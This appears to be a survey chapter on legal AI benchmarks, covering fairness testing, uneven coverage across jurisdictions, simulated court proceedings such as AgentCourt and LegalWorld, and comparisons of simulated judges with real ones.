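A counterfactual test needs no reference judgment. It compares a model's decision in a case with its decision in an altered version of that case, so a biased court cannot distort the result. JudiFair's measures of inconsistency and bias work this way, and only its measures of accuracy and unequal error depend on the real sentences. However, a model can pass a counterfactual test by being equally wrong about everyone, and one that gave 60 months for every crime would get a perfect score.

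JudiFair's results also suggest that the models' bias comes only partly from court records. Hu and colleagues found effects of sexual orientation, which Chinese judgments seldom mention. If six models sentence women more harshly while human courts tend to be more lenient towards them, those models are not simply copying the courts. Correcting the reference judgments would therefore not be enough to make the models fair, and their behaviour would still need separate testing.

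Another reply is to keep past judgments but use them only to evaluate predictions. A lawyer advising a client wants to know what the court is likely to do, including any bias it has. Past judgments are the right standard for that question, but a poor one for what a court should do. The two forms of question in the study by Bhargava and colleagues show that at least some models can tell these tasks apart. JudiFair combines them, since its prompt instructs the model to decide the case but its accuracy score treats the answer as a prediction.

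To decide what a court should do, legal experts could read the file with the defendant's sex, ethnicity and other irrelevant traits removed, then set a range of acceptable sentences. This would be slow, and experts may disagree, as the Thai examiners did over the essays on a director's authority. It also would not remove unfairness already in the facts of the case. If the police search one group more often, its members will have more previous convictions for the same conduct, and an expert who does not know the defendant's ethnicity will still see a longer record.

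## Which legal systems do the benchmarks cover, and do results carry over to others?

JudiFair shows how models sentence defendants under Chinese criminal law, but not whether the results apply to courts in other countries. Most legal benchmarks have the same limitation, because researchers usually write them for a single country's law.

### What exists, and where

Coverage has widened since 2025. *JBE-QA* (Cao, Nishino and colleagues, 2025) turns ten years of Japanese bar exam questions into 3,464 true-or-false statements. *The Massive Legal Embedding Benchmark (MLEB)* (Butler, Butler and Malec, 2025) tests how well software finds legal documents from six mostly English-speaking jurisdictions. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has models interview simulated clients about disputes under Chinese and US law. *CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives models the same facts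 under Chinese, Californian and German law. Vals AI and the investor NextLadder Ventures tested legal help in six US states (EconoTimes, *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations*).

Other Asian countries have large datasets too. *BLAD* (Sakhawat, 2026), which presents a collection of Bangladeshi statutes, lists IL-TUR for India and LBOX Open for South Korea. Liu and colleagues describe SimuCourt, which tests simulated courts on 420 Chinese judgments.

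| Jurisdiction | Benchmark | Year | Task | Agent or interactive test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | LawBench | 2023 | Memorising, understanding and applying law | No |
| China | LegalAgentBench | 2024 | Multi-step searches with tools | Yes |
| China | SimuCourt | 2024 | Simulated courts | Yes |
| China | J1-Envs | 2025 | Consultations, drafting and hearings | Yes |
| China, US | DLawBench | 2026 | Client interview and memo | Yes |
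| China, California, Germany | CrossLex | 2026 | Choosing conclusions and citing sources | No |
| US | LegalBench | 2023 | 162 reasoning tasks | No |
| US | Legal Research Bench | 2026 | Research with search tools | Yes |
| Six US states | Vals AI and NextLadder test | 2026 | Conversations with people seeking help | Yes |
| US, UK, EU, Australia, Ireland, Singapore | MLEB | 2025 | Document search | No |
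| Switzerland | LEXAM | 2025 | University law exams | No |
| Japan | JBE-QA | 2025 | Bar exam statements | No |
| Taiwan | TW-LegalBench | 2026 | Exam questions and predicting judgments | No |
| South Korea | LBOX Open | 2022 | Predicting, classifying and summarising cases | No |
| South Korea | TriBench-Ko | 2026 | A judge's routine work | No |
| India | IL-TUR | 2024 | Eight tasks in English and nine Indian languages | No |
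| India | SAMVAD | 2025 | Simulated judicial deliberation | Yes |

The table is incomplete. It leaves out, for example, the Arabic-language benchmarks that Küçük and Can describe, so a country's absence does not mean that nobody has tested AI on its law.

### Mostly Chinese or mostly American?

Liu and colleagues found that most evaluations use Chinese law, while *TW-LegalBench* and Sakhawat describe a field dominated by English-language common law. These accounts may differ because they cover different kinds of test.

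A comparison of seven earlier benchmarks by Zhang and colleagues supports this. The three without interaction (LegalBench, LEXAM and LegalBench-RAG, a test of document search) use American or European material. The four with at least some interaction (LegalAgentBench, LexRAG, LeCoDe and J1-Envs) all use Chinese law. A survey of agents like Liu and colleagues' would naturally include more of the interactive benchmarks.

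But seven benchmarks are a small sample, and many static tests cover Chinese law. Besides LawBench, there are LexEval, with 14,150 questions, and CAIL2018, with 2.6 million criminal cases. China might also lead in static tests if we counted cases instead of benchmarks.

The two papers on the other side also contain evidence against their claim. The abstract of *TW-LegalBench* contrasts common-law benchmarks in English with civil-law benchmarks in Simplified Chinese, so it treats China as a second centre. Sakhawat bases the claim about common law on work from 2023, and elsewhere says that China and South Korea lead in large legal datasets.

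The kind of test therefore explains part of the conflict. Interactive tests were mostly Chinese until 2025, while static tests formed two large groups, one in English and one in Chinese. This pattern has since weakened because several agent tests from 2026 use US law. Both sides are right that most other countries have far less coverage.

### Why coverage is uneven

Some courts publish judgments in a form that is convenient for building benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues took Chinese cases from China Judgments Online, a public database, and US cases from CourtListener, a free archive. They kept only cases whose judgments set out the parties' claims, the court's findings and its reasoning in enough detail. *TW-LegalBench* uses only criminal judgments with separate sections for the result, the facts and the reasoning. Courts that publish short or loosely structured rulings would supply few usable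 cases under these rules.

The choice of courts also determines which areas of law a benchmark covers. The US cases in DLawBench come only from federal courts. Its Chinese cases include family and inheritance disputes, but its US categories have no equivalent because state courts handle most such disputes in the US.

Preparing legal texts for a benchmark can take a lot of work, as it did in Bangladesh. Sakhawat collected 1,484 acts, dating from 1799 to 2025, from the government's legal portal, where the page layouts were inconsistent and the texts were in Bengali, English or a mixture. The collection contains no court decisions, and someone would still have to write test questions to turn it into a benchmark.

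Protecting privacy adds another step to preparing court cases for a benchmark. Taiwan's judicial authority anonymises judgments before releasing them as open data. Zhang and colleagues had to replace the names in Chinese cases and remove the parties' names from US ones. Researchers can manage this where courts allow publication and reuse, but not where courts release nothing. None of these papers compares countries' privacy or reuse rules, so it is unclear how much of the uneven coverage such rules explain.

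Exams are an easier source because many come with official answers. *TW-LegalBench* takes 16,493 multiple-choice items and 117 essay questions from exams that Taiwan's exam ministry publishes. JBE-QA uses bar exams that Japan's justice ministry publishes.

But exam questions tend to be about settled law. The Taiwanese team removed questions with several accepted answers. It also suspects that examiners avoid recently amended rules, and gives this as a reason why models did about equally well on the 2020 and 2024 exams. If examiners do avoid these rules, a model with outdated knowledge could still score well.

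Without official answers, researchers need local lawyers. Zhang and colleagues employed 25 legal experts to prepare 461 cases. Two Indian datasets, known as AILA, instead use automatic pairings of the facts of Supreme Court cases with the cases and statutes that lawyers had cited. The stated reason was that using experts would have taken "a significant amount of financial resources and time". Butler and colleagues inspected the datasets and found many pairs that had nothing to do with each other, which makes the datasets unreliable as benchmarks.

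### Speaking the language and knowing the law

A model may fail a Taiwanese exam because it reads Chinese poorly or because it does not know Taiwanese law. To separate these causes, *TW-LegalBench* translated the 2024 multiple-choice questions into English and into Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China. GPT-4o's overall accuracy stayed about the same, so language was probably not its main obstacle.

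Results for individual statutes did change. English improved them for the law on civil servants' declarations of property, which borrows heavily from US ethics law, but worsened them for rules that contain local numerical thresholds, such as tax codes.

All 13 models in the study got one inheritance question wrong. In it, a widowed parent gives one son NT$1.5 million to study abroad and the other NT$1.5 million to open a business, then dies leaving NT$3 million in cash. The models had to work out how much the first son inherits. Eleven answered NT$1.5 million, half the cash.

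The correct answer is NT$2.25 million. Taiwan's Civil Code treats the money for the business as an advance on the inheritance, but not the money for studying. The amount to divide is therefore 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 million, and each son's share is 2.25 million. The second son has already received 1.5 million of his share, so he gets 0.75 million of the cash. If a model has not learned this rule, even a perfect translation would not help it.

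Training on local text helps. Cao and colleagues tested three general models with and without further training on Japanese text. With no examples in the prompt, the Japanese versions scored between 0.01 and 0.07 higher on F1, which runs from 0 to 1. General ability mattered more. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.814 with reasoning switched on, compared with 0.698 for the best Japanese model.

Local training may matter most for exact citations. A small Taiwanese version of Llama cited the right provisions of Taiwanese criminal law 9.9% of the time, compared with 5.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both rates are far too low for practical use, and the Taiwanese team attributes the small model's lead to memorised judgments.

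Some low scores are due to the required answer format, not to language or law. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored 0.055 on JBE-QA with no examples and 0.751 with four. Cao and colleagues asked for only a 1 or 0 and counted any other reply as "false". The model usually added an explanation, so it lost credit even when it correctly identified a true statement.

### Knowing the law but not the local office

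The Vals AI and NextLadder test covers both explaining the law and finding nearby legal aid groups, which someone facing eviction may need just as much. Its 252 published scenarios concern state law in California, Louisiana, Maryland, New York, Texas and Virginia, and another 252 are private. GPT-5 plays the person seeking help. The tested model can search the web and ask questions, and an automated evaluator scores the exchange against rubrics written by experts.

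According to EconoTimes, the 23 models met 78% to 87% of the criteria for explaining legal concepts, but only 30% to 50% when they had to identify a specific service. For 21 of them, at least 70% of final responses included a national directory, which leaves users to work out which listed organisation serves their area.

Qwen 3.8 Max scored highest overall with 76.37%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 74.94% and Wonder Full with 74.68%, but these gaps are within the margin of error. No model reached 80%, the threshold Vals AI set for a dependable first contact.

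These results show that good coverage of a country's law is weak evidence of local usefulness. The models had web access, so the problem was at least partly in finding or selecting the right organisation. Sacra's *Vals AI* lists Next Ladder Ventures among the investors in Vals AI's August 2026 funding round. That investment is a reason to want an outside replication, although it does not obviously favour any of the models.

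### The same facts under three laws

To find out whether a model's ability carries over between countries, researchers need to hold the facts constant and change only the law. MultiLegalBench (2026) covers several legal systems and languages, but Yang and colleagues note that it does not test the same facts under each legal system. They built CrossLex to do this and described it in an August 2026 paper.

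CrossLex covers 55 legal issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law. Each issue has seven versions of the facts, and the resulting 385 fact groups produce 6,149 test items. The fact descriptions contain no clues to the country.

In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China, the contract's validity may depend on whether the guardian ratifies it. In California, the minor may be able to cancel it. In Germany, the contract may need a legal representative's consent beforehand or approval afterwards.

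The benchmark turns such facts into three tasks. In the first, the model determines the result in one named jurisdiction. In the second, it chooses the correct combination of conclusions for all three jurisdictions from a set of answer options. In the third, it matches one conclusion from a pool to each jurisdiction.

The second task can be easier than it looks, because a model that is sure only of the California rule will find the right option if all the others get California wrong. Matching also requires the model to distinguish the Chinese rule from the German one, which is harder because both depend on an adult's approval.

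Models must also cite their legal sources. The Grounded Joint score combines the answer with the citations:

Grounded Joint = (1/N) × Σ (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) × citation F1

If the reference lists two provisions and the model cites one of them plus an irrelevant one, its citation F1 is 0.5, because half of its citations are right and it has found half of the required ones. The model then scores 0.5 if its answer is correct and 0 if the answer is wrong.

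The table gives results for nine of the 17 models, in per cent.

| Model | One jurisdiction | Combination | Matching, all three right | Matching, China | Matching, California | Matching, Germany | Grounded Joint, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 86.9 | 91.8 | 95.3 | 95.5 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8 | 99.6 | 71.8 | 79.5 | 89.9 | 94.4 | 47.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8 | 99.1 | 62.7 | 78.0 | 88.1 | 82.6 | 48.3 |
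| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.1 | 99.4 | 51.3 | 65.7 | 84.7 | 82.8 | 44.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 43.7 | 47.6 | 46.6 | 50.7 | 38.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 99.1 | 40.5 | 45.3 | 42.4 | 45.3 | 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.8 | 86.6 | 30.4 | 39.4 | 45.5 | 47.9 | 34.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1 | 97.0 | 27.6 | 42.4 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5 | 89.2 | 12.1 | 37.9 | 41.2 | 34.3 | 23.4 |

Weaker models' ability in one legal system does not carry over to others. On the first task, Qwen3-8B scored 94.8% for China, 89.6% for California and 57.1% for Germany. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 96.1% for China to 72.7% for Germany. The strongest models did almost equally well in all three jurisdictions.

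Those high scores are less impressive given how the team selected items. Qwen-3.6-Plus wrote the candidate questions, and GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro answered them independently. An item passed only if all three models agreed on the answer and their citations matched the approved sources. The team rejected or revised the rest, and two legally trained reviewers checked each item that passed.

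This filter removes badly written questions, but it probably also removes hard ones, including those where the law is obscure or unsettled. It may also favour newer versions of the models that did the filtering. The scores of 99.6% for GPT-5.6 and 100% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first task are therefore weak evidence of how well these models know German or Californian law in general.

Yang and colleagues conclude from the matching task that models can find plausible conclusions but have trouble assigning them to the right jurisdiction. The results of GPT-5.6 and Gemini do not fit this explanation well. GPT-5.6 failed 56.3% of the matching items. If the figures for each jurisdiction cover the same items, it got an average of about 2.8 of the three jurisdictions wrong per failed item. A model that had only confused China with Germany would still get California right. Claude's failures look more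 like this kind of confusion, since it got an average of 1.3 jurisdictions wrong.

These failures are even more surprising because the filter kept only items on which GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the same answer. Their successors still failed more than half of the matching items. The new models may have misread the instructions or, as in JBE-QA, answered in a form that the scoring code did not accept. The raw answers could show what went wrong, and the team plans to release its materials once the paper is accepted.

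The citation results are easier to believe, because almost every model shows the same gap between answer accuracy and Grounded Joint score. On the first task, GPT-5.6 answered 99.6% of the questions correctly but had a Grounded Joint score of only 59.8%. As with LegalCiteBench, models may have lost some points for citing adequate sources that the reference does not list.

Giving models retrieved legal texts raised Grounded Joint scores only slightly, while training small models on CrossLex raised them substantially. However, the team split the training and test data by fact group, with seven groups for each legal issue, so a model could train on several versions of the teenager's membership and then be tested on another. The improvement shows that models can learn these 55 issues, but not that the training helps with a new issue or a fourth country.

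### When the user does not name the country

CrossLex names the jurisdictions, whereas *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* tests seven models on 60 short prompts that name no country, such as "Legal protections against discrimination". Each model received every prompt in English and in Chinese, under three sets of instructions. A bilingual annotator recorded which country's rules each of the 2,520 answers relied on.

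With no added instructions, the four American models used US rules in 29.2% of answers to English prompts and Chinese rules in 42.9% of answers to Chinese prompts. Most of the other answers were general or compared several countries, which is safer for the user. When instructed to give a single answer, the seven models together used US rules for 74.5% of the English prompts and Chinese rules for 53.3% of the Chinese prompts.

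All seven models showed the same tendency, and the language of the prompt mattered more than where the developer was based. GPT-5.4, an American model, never relied on US rules when prompted in Chinese. A Chinese-speaking teenager in California who asked about the membership could therefore be told that the contract depends on a guardian's ratification, without learning about the right to cancel it.

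The prompts only name a topic, while real questions usually contain more clues to the user's location. The English and Chinese versions may also differ in nuance, and companies may add hidden instructions for particular regions. The study therefore shows how the deployed models behave but doesn't prove that language alone causes that behavior. A model can largely avoid the problem by asking where the user lives, and a benchmark could give credit for asking.

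### Do rankings carry over?

Someone choosing a model may care more about whether the best model for one country is also the best for another than about its exact score. DLawBench allows a direct comparison because it ranks 26 models separately on 264 Chinese cases and 197 US cases. In each case, the model interviews a simulated client for up to ten turns and then writes a memo. The rankings use a score from 0 to 1 for how well the memo handles the facts and the legal issues.

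| Model | Chinese law: rank (score) | US law: rank (score) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 (0.612) | 1 (0.512) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 (0.510) | 4 (0.433) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 (0.500) | 12 (0.347) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 (0.438) | 5 (0.429) |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 12 (0.425) | 18 (0.263) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16 (0.375) | 10 (0.378) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 21 (0.338) | 11 (0.359) |

The top four and bottom three models are the same in both rankings, in the same order. The correlation between the rankings is 0.88 across all 26 models but only 0.69 among the 19 in the middle, where Grok 4.1 Fast moves ten places. A law firm choosing between mid-ranked models would need results for its own jurisdiction.

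Models may have a modest home advantage. The 14 general-purpose models from Chinese developers scored 0.09 lower on average for US law than for Chinese law, while the 11 American models scored 0.05 lower. But OpenAI's three models each scored about 0.10 lower, so a developer's home country doesn't reliably predict the size of any one model's gap.

The lower scores do not show that US law is harder for models, because the US cases also have more facts to uncover within the same ten turns (13.5 on average, compared with 10.9) and more legal issues for the memo to address. They also come from different areas of law, which can affect scores more than the country does. GPT-5.5 scored 0.720 on US tort cases, which concern civil wrongs such as negligence, and 0.231 on US privacy cases. A general score for US law may therefore not carry over even to a different kind of US case.

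### Are some comparisons inappropriate?

Butler and colleagues argue that legal systems can differ so fundamentally, as common law and Sharia law do, that some comparisons between them are inappropriate. Their paper is about embedding models, which turn texts into numbers so that a search system can find related documents. An earlier search benchmark had added two German datasets and one Chinese dataset to its English ones. Butler and colleagues say this mostly introduces bias and noise for anyone searching English-language legal material.

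This is a good argument against averaging. If a model retrieves German cases well and Australian tax guidance badly, its average score describes neither ability and depends on how many datasets come from each country. The argument is much weaker against testing both and publishing the scores separately, as Zhang and colleagues do, because a firm with offices in Berlin and Sydney needs both scores.

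MLEB has the same problem. Its overall score averages results from searches for Singaporean judgments, Irish statutes and decisions under the EU's data protection law, although most EU countries have civil-law systems. Butler and colleagues also work for Isaacus, whose model ranks first with 86.03, followed by Voyage 3 Large with 85.71. That gap is small enough that a different choice of datasets could change which model ranks first.

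CrossLex deals with the objection by including only issues that all three legal systems have to resolve in some form. Every country needs a rule for teenagers who sign contracts, so comparing those rules is reasonable. But this excludes law that has no foreign counterpart, which may be where models are weakest. All 13 models got the same 290 Taiwanese exam questions wrong. Those questions involved 149 statutes, including some that only a benchmark written for Taiwan would cover, such as the law that governs the National Palace Museum and one that limits farm rents to 37.5%.

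## How do language models act out a court case?

Several of the tests above, such as J1-Envs, use language models as clients, parties, lawyers or judges. The models exchange text, and ordinary software controls which documents each one receives and which one responds next.

### One loan dispute, from case file to score

One example is a Chinese case in *LegalWorld*. In 2012, an investor paid a property developer 10 million yuan under an agreement that promised a 20% stake in a project. The bank transfer was marked "loan", but the developer wrote on the receipt that the money was for a land auction. The investor never helped run the project and received no dividends. The developer returned 2 million in 2018, and the investor now wants the other 8 million plus interest. The developer may reply that the money was an investment and that investors share losses.

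DeepSeek-V3.2 first extracts the parties, claims, defences, evidence, findings and result from the real judgments, and software divides this material among the roles. Each side receives its own facts, evidence and minimum terms for a settlement, and does not see the other side's evidence until the court investigates the facts. The judge does not receive either side's private goals, and no role receives the real verdict.

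Each model then receives a role prompt. Lawyers must not invent facts, should speak for about three to six sentences at a time and must let the judge run the hearing. The client's prompt sets four traits to high, medium or low: legal knowledge, willingness to disclose facts, emotional stability and ability to recount events in order. A client with low willingness should withhold damaging facts or be vague about them until the lawyer has earned some trust.

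The case goes through a consultation, the drafting of a complaint or defence, a trial, the drafting of appeal documents and an appeal hearing. J1-Envs starts each setting anew from the case file, but *LegalWorld* passes documents from one stage to the next, so a claim missing from the complaint can cause problems at trial.

The trial follows much the same fixed order as a civil hearing in J1-Envs. During the evidence and debate stages, the judge model picks the next speaker by starting its turn with a set phrase, such as one that addresses the plaintiff's lawyer. It uses another set phrase to end the stage. A trial lasts at most 60 turns.

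Lawyers and clients keep written notes that carry over between stages. In the loan case, the lawyer's notes list what each document proves, argue that the "investment" was really a loan, and mark the start date for interest as unconfirmed. The lawyers and the judge can also search for statutes. Finally, the judge model writes a judgment, unless both sides accept mediation. Software or an LLM grader compares the judgment with the real one, or scores the work of the lawyer under test.

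### Testing, practice and teaching

Researchers use simulated proceedings for three purposes, each with its own requirements. One is to test a model by placing it in a single role, as J1-Envs does. The models in the other roles must then behave consistently and reveal only what they are supposed to. Otherwise, the score will partly reflect an easy client or a weak opponent.

A model can also practise on many cases and keep lessons from them. This works only if the simulated verdicts or grades reward sound legal work and the improvement carries over to new cases. An agent that practises before a simulated judge that accepts weak arguments may learn arguments that work only on that judge.

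The third purpose is to study or teach legal process. A researcher might put the simulated judge under public pressure and see how the verdict changes, but the result applies to real courts only if real judges react similarly. Students need a simulation that presents realistic difficulties and responds to good technique.

Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between The Lines*, describe WitnessSim, which lets junior lawyers practise depositions (questioning a witness under oath before trial). It represents the witness by six numbers between 0 and 1, including composure and knowledge, and updates them after every question. The stress a question causes is

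Stress = 0.5 × pressure + 0.3 × topic sensitivity + 0.2 (if it is a leading question)

A leading question with a pressure score of 0.5 on a harmless topic causes the simulated witness stress of 0.45. Stress lowers the witness's composure, which gradually returns to that witness's normal level. Vetticaden and colleagues warn that practising on an unrealistically compliant witness may teach the wrong lessons. They have not yet measured whether trainees improve.

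In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) use language models to simulate the questions of US Supreme Court justices. They assess realism and teaching value separately, because a plausible question may still fail to expose a weak argument. In one test, the advocate suddenly argues for the other side, and a useful simulated justice should object. Zhang and colleagues found that the models were too agreeable and asked too few types of question, and that simpler evaluations would have missed both faults.

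### AgentCourt: learning from 1,000 simulated cases

*AgentCourt* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2024) was an early system built for practice. GPT-4o-mini played every role in 1,000 civil cases based on complaints and defences from Chinese courts, and the lawyer agents took either side. After each case, they added to three collections of notes, on statutes, debating experience and past cases, but the underlying model did not change.

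The team then gave the agent 124 multiple-choice questions about courtroom dialogue. Its accuracy rose from 52.4% to 64.5% (from 65 correct answers to 80), a gain of 12.1 percentage points, which the paper reports as 12.1%. GPT-4o-mini with an ordinary search over the case database answered 72 correctly. If the two results are treated as independent, the practised agent's eight-question lead is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

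The test is also similar to the training. GPT-4o-mini drafted the questions, although senior lawyers checked and refined them. The practised agent gained only 1.6 to 3.4 points on four tasks from LawBench, which other researchers wrote. ChatLaw-33B, a specialised legal model, got only one question right, but it often failed to produce a valid reply.

As a more independent check, lawyers from a law firm assessed debates in 40 cases. They preferred the practised agent's legal knowledge to the search version's in 70% of comparisons. The figure was 52.5% against a version that had practised on only 500 cases, so the second 500 apparently added little.

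One example casts doubt on the simulated judge. In a dispute over cargo released without permission, the practised agent won $27,509.40 as the plaintiff's lawyer. In a rerun, it represented the defendant and defeated every claim. Chen, Fan and colleagues present this as a sign of balanced ability. But it also means the judge sided with the better debater both times, although the facts were the same. Lawyers influence real cases too, but an agent that learns from such verdicts may learn more about persuasion than about law.

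### Civil Court Simulation: does acting out the trial help?

*Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates court proceedings using 100 Chinese civil cases. Models play the judge, the plaintiff and the defendant through five stages, from preliminaries to judgment. A summary model writes notes after the main stages, and the agents can search more than 17,000 legal provisions. Only the grader, Kimi-K2.5, has access to the real judgment.

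The grader scores five aspects of each simulated judgment. The overall conclusion counts for 35% of the total, amounts for 25%, the allocation of liability for 20%, and the legal basis and the handling of multiple parties or claims for 10% each.

For comparison, the same judge model wrote a judgment from the facts without a trial. Acting out the trial raised the total score from 5.11 to 5.19 with Kimi-K2.5 as judge, from 4.68 to 5.03 with DeepSeek, and from 4.98 to 5.31 with GLM. Kimi's largest gain was on liability (5.44 to 5.86), while its score for the overall conclusion fell slightly.

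These gains may come from searching for statutes rather than from the simulated trial. The simulated judge could search for statutes, whereas the direct method apparently had only the case facts. In a separate test on 30 cases, removing the search lowered the score by 0.38, more than any of the three gains. A fairer comparison would give the direct method the same search tool.

Chen, Li and colleagues then varied conditions at five levels, which they call layers, using the same 30 cases.

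| Layer | Change | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Standard set-up | 5.47 |
| Law and facts | No statute search | 5.09 |
| Law and facts | No court-established facts | 4.95 |
| Information | Stronger plaintiff | 5.82 |
| Information | Stronger defendant | 4.91 |
| Information | Different order of evidence | 5.09 |
| Judge | Formalist | 4.84 |
| Judge | Focused on substance | 4.57 |
| Judge | Highly empathetic | 4.91 |
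| Judge | Impatient | 4.66 |
| Organisation | Pressure to close cases | 4.89 |
| Society | Pressure from public opinion | 5.14 |

They argue that these systematic, interpretable changes support the simulation's reliability, but there are other explanations. A formalist judge and one focused on substance are near opposites, yet both scored lower, which could happen if any extra instruction disturbed a prompt that already worked well. The score measures only closeness to the real judgment, not whether public pressure helped the plaintiff or the defendant. With 30 cases and no margins of error, some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

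The standard judge also receives facts that the real court established, although the court's judgment is hidden from it. It therefore has less need to decide whose evidence to believe, which is a large part of many trials.

### LegalWorld: what the human ratings cover

*LegalWorld* has much more evidence from human raters. It recruited 217 law students and people with legal coursework, who gave 18,992 ratings of 100 simulated cases. The ratings averaged 8.96 out of 10 for how faithfully the stages followed procedure and how well they fitted together, and 8.98 for how consistently the models kept to their roles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 8.00 and 8.80 on the same scales.

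The raters saw only simulated cases, with no real transcripts or deliberately flawed hearings for comparison, so it is unclear how low they would have marked a bad hearing. About 73% of their ratings were 9 or 10. Claude gave the judges higher marks than the students did (9.48 against 8.93) and gave the lawyers slightly higher marks too, although the paper treats Claude's marks as a conservative lower bound.

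The simulated judgments scored 8.28 out of 10 for agreement with the real ones, based on rules that compare elements extracted from both texts, not on an LLM grader. The average includes 9.36 for having the standard sections and 8.89 for details such as names and amounts, many of which the case file already supplies. The verdict scored 7.98 and the cited law 7.02. The formula is also lenient, because it takes the square root of partial numerical matches, which turns 0.64 into 0.80, and skips unavailable elements instead of counting them as zero.

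Six models then took turns as the lawyer under test, and none led on every skill. In first-instance documents, Kimi-K2.5 scored 0.80 out of 1 for identifying the parties, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.53. At the first trial, GPT-5.2 led on the use of evidence, with 0.61 to Kimi-K2.5's 0.55. Claude marked the speeches and the less mechanical parts of the documents. The students rated whether the hearing looked right, not whether the lawyer's legal analysis was correct, so their ratings do not validate these marks.

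*LegalWorld* also tested whether early work affects later stages by replacing the lawyer's drafts. Better drafts raised first-trial scores from 54.7 to 62.7 out of 100, and damaged ones lowered them from 55.1 to 28.2. Part of this effect comes from the test's design, because *LegalWorld* improved drafts by aligning them with the reference answer, and speeches score higher at trial when they match the lawyer's pleadings.

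In a small practice experiment, the lawyer agent wrote reusable advice after finishing cases. Its average score rose from 61.56 to 65.29, a gain of 3.73 points. The gain was 4.20 points on the cases the advice came from and 2.34 on other cases of the same type. The smaller gain is the better estimate of what the agent learned. The agent also saw evaluation results when writing the advice, so it may have learned some of the grader's preferences.

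### When models write, act and mark

An evaluation becomes circular when the same model, or a similar one, supplies the case, plays the roles and marks the result. A mistake that the models share can then pass as correct. This risk arises at different points in the three systems.

| System | Written by a model | Main roles | Marking | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCourt | Test questions, by GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | Answer key; GPT-4o-mini for debates | Lawyers refined the questions and judged 40 cases |
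| Civil Court Simulation | Notes during the trial, by Kimi-K2.5 | Kimi-K2.5 as judge, Qwen3.5-27B as the parties | Kimi-K2.5, using the real judgment | None reported |
| LegalWorld | Case files and reference answers, by DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3.5-Plus, except for the lawyer under test | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and fixed rules | 217 raters assessed procedure and roles |

Real judgments limit the problem in Civil Court Simulation, because the grader has an outside standard. Kimi also shows no obvious favouritism. When seven-way...

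## How closely do simulated judges, lawyers, witnesses and jurors match real ones?

Researchers check some simulations against real judgments, but a simulated court can agree with a real one for bad reasons. Appeal courts uphold most of the decisions they review, so a program that always wrote "affirmed" would match most real appeals without reading them. In their survey, Liu and colleagues named a third gap, that researchers had not sufficiently validated simulated proceedings. Several teams have compared simulated participants with real people, some before the survey appeared. How closely the two match depends heavily on the kind of comparison.

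### Five kinds of evidence

Evidence that a simulation resembles reality runs from weak to strong, roughly in this order:

1. It looks plausible. The students who rated *LegalWorld* gave evidence of this kind. Fluent text can pass even if the people in it behave wrongly.
2. It reaches the same verdicts as real courts. Always giving the most common answer can be enough.
3. It follows the same steps, such as those on the J1-Eval checklist. A simulated judge can complete every step and still decide for reasons that would not move a real one.
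4. It responds to a changed fact as people do. If real judges are more lenient towards a remorseful defendant, the simulated judge should be more lenient by a similar amount.
5. It predicts new cases. Researchers record the simulated verdict before the real one exists, so neither the case file nor the model's training data can contain the answer.

For all five, a match with real people may be luck if a second run, a small change in wording or a different model reverses the result.

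### Judge AI: 31 judges, 91 students and GPT-4o

*Judge AI* provides evidence of the fourth kind. In it, Posner and Saran reused an experiment that Spamann and Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges and later on 91 law students. Participants acted as appeal judges in a war crimes case adapted from a real one at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The defendant had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the legal issue was whether a conviction requires proof that he directed his help specifically at the crimes.

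The experiment varied the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant was, a 2×2 design with four versions of the case. Some participants read an earlier decision that such proof is unnecessary, which supports affirming the conviction, and the others read one that requires it, which supports reversing. The defendant was either a man who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or one who ridiculed the tribunal. GPT-4o decided each version 25 times.

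The table shows how often each group affirmed the conviction. The figures are calculated from the published averages and differences between groups. In the last column, GPT-4o was instead asked to predict how many of 25 judges would affirm.

| Precedent supports | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o | GPT-4o's prediction for judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirming | Sympathetic | 40% (4 of 10) | 91% | 100% | 72% |
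| Affirming | Unsympathetic | 100% (7 of 7) | 92% | 96% | 72% |
| Reversing | Sympathetic | 83% (5 of 6) | 60% | 80% | 72% |
| Reversing | Unsympathetic | 88% (7 of 8) | 61% | 72% | 68% |

The largest gap is in the first row, where GPT-4o affirmed 60 percentage points more often than the judges. Across all four versions, the judges affirmed in 56% of cases with a sympathetic defendant and 93% of cases with an unsympathetic one. Precedent significantly affected the decisions of GPT-4o and the students, but whether the defendant was sympathetic did not. Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o is a "formalist", meaning that it follows the law and ignores other considerations, and that it resembles students more than judges.

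The human evidence in this comparison is limited. The 60-point gap depends on ten judges, so the true rate for similar judges could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. The sympathy effect also comes almost entirely from the six of those ten who reversed. When the precedent supported reversal, judges treated the two defendants about the same.

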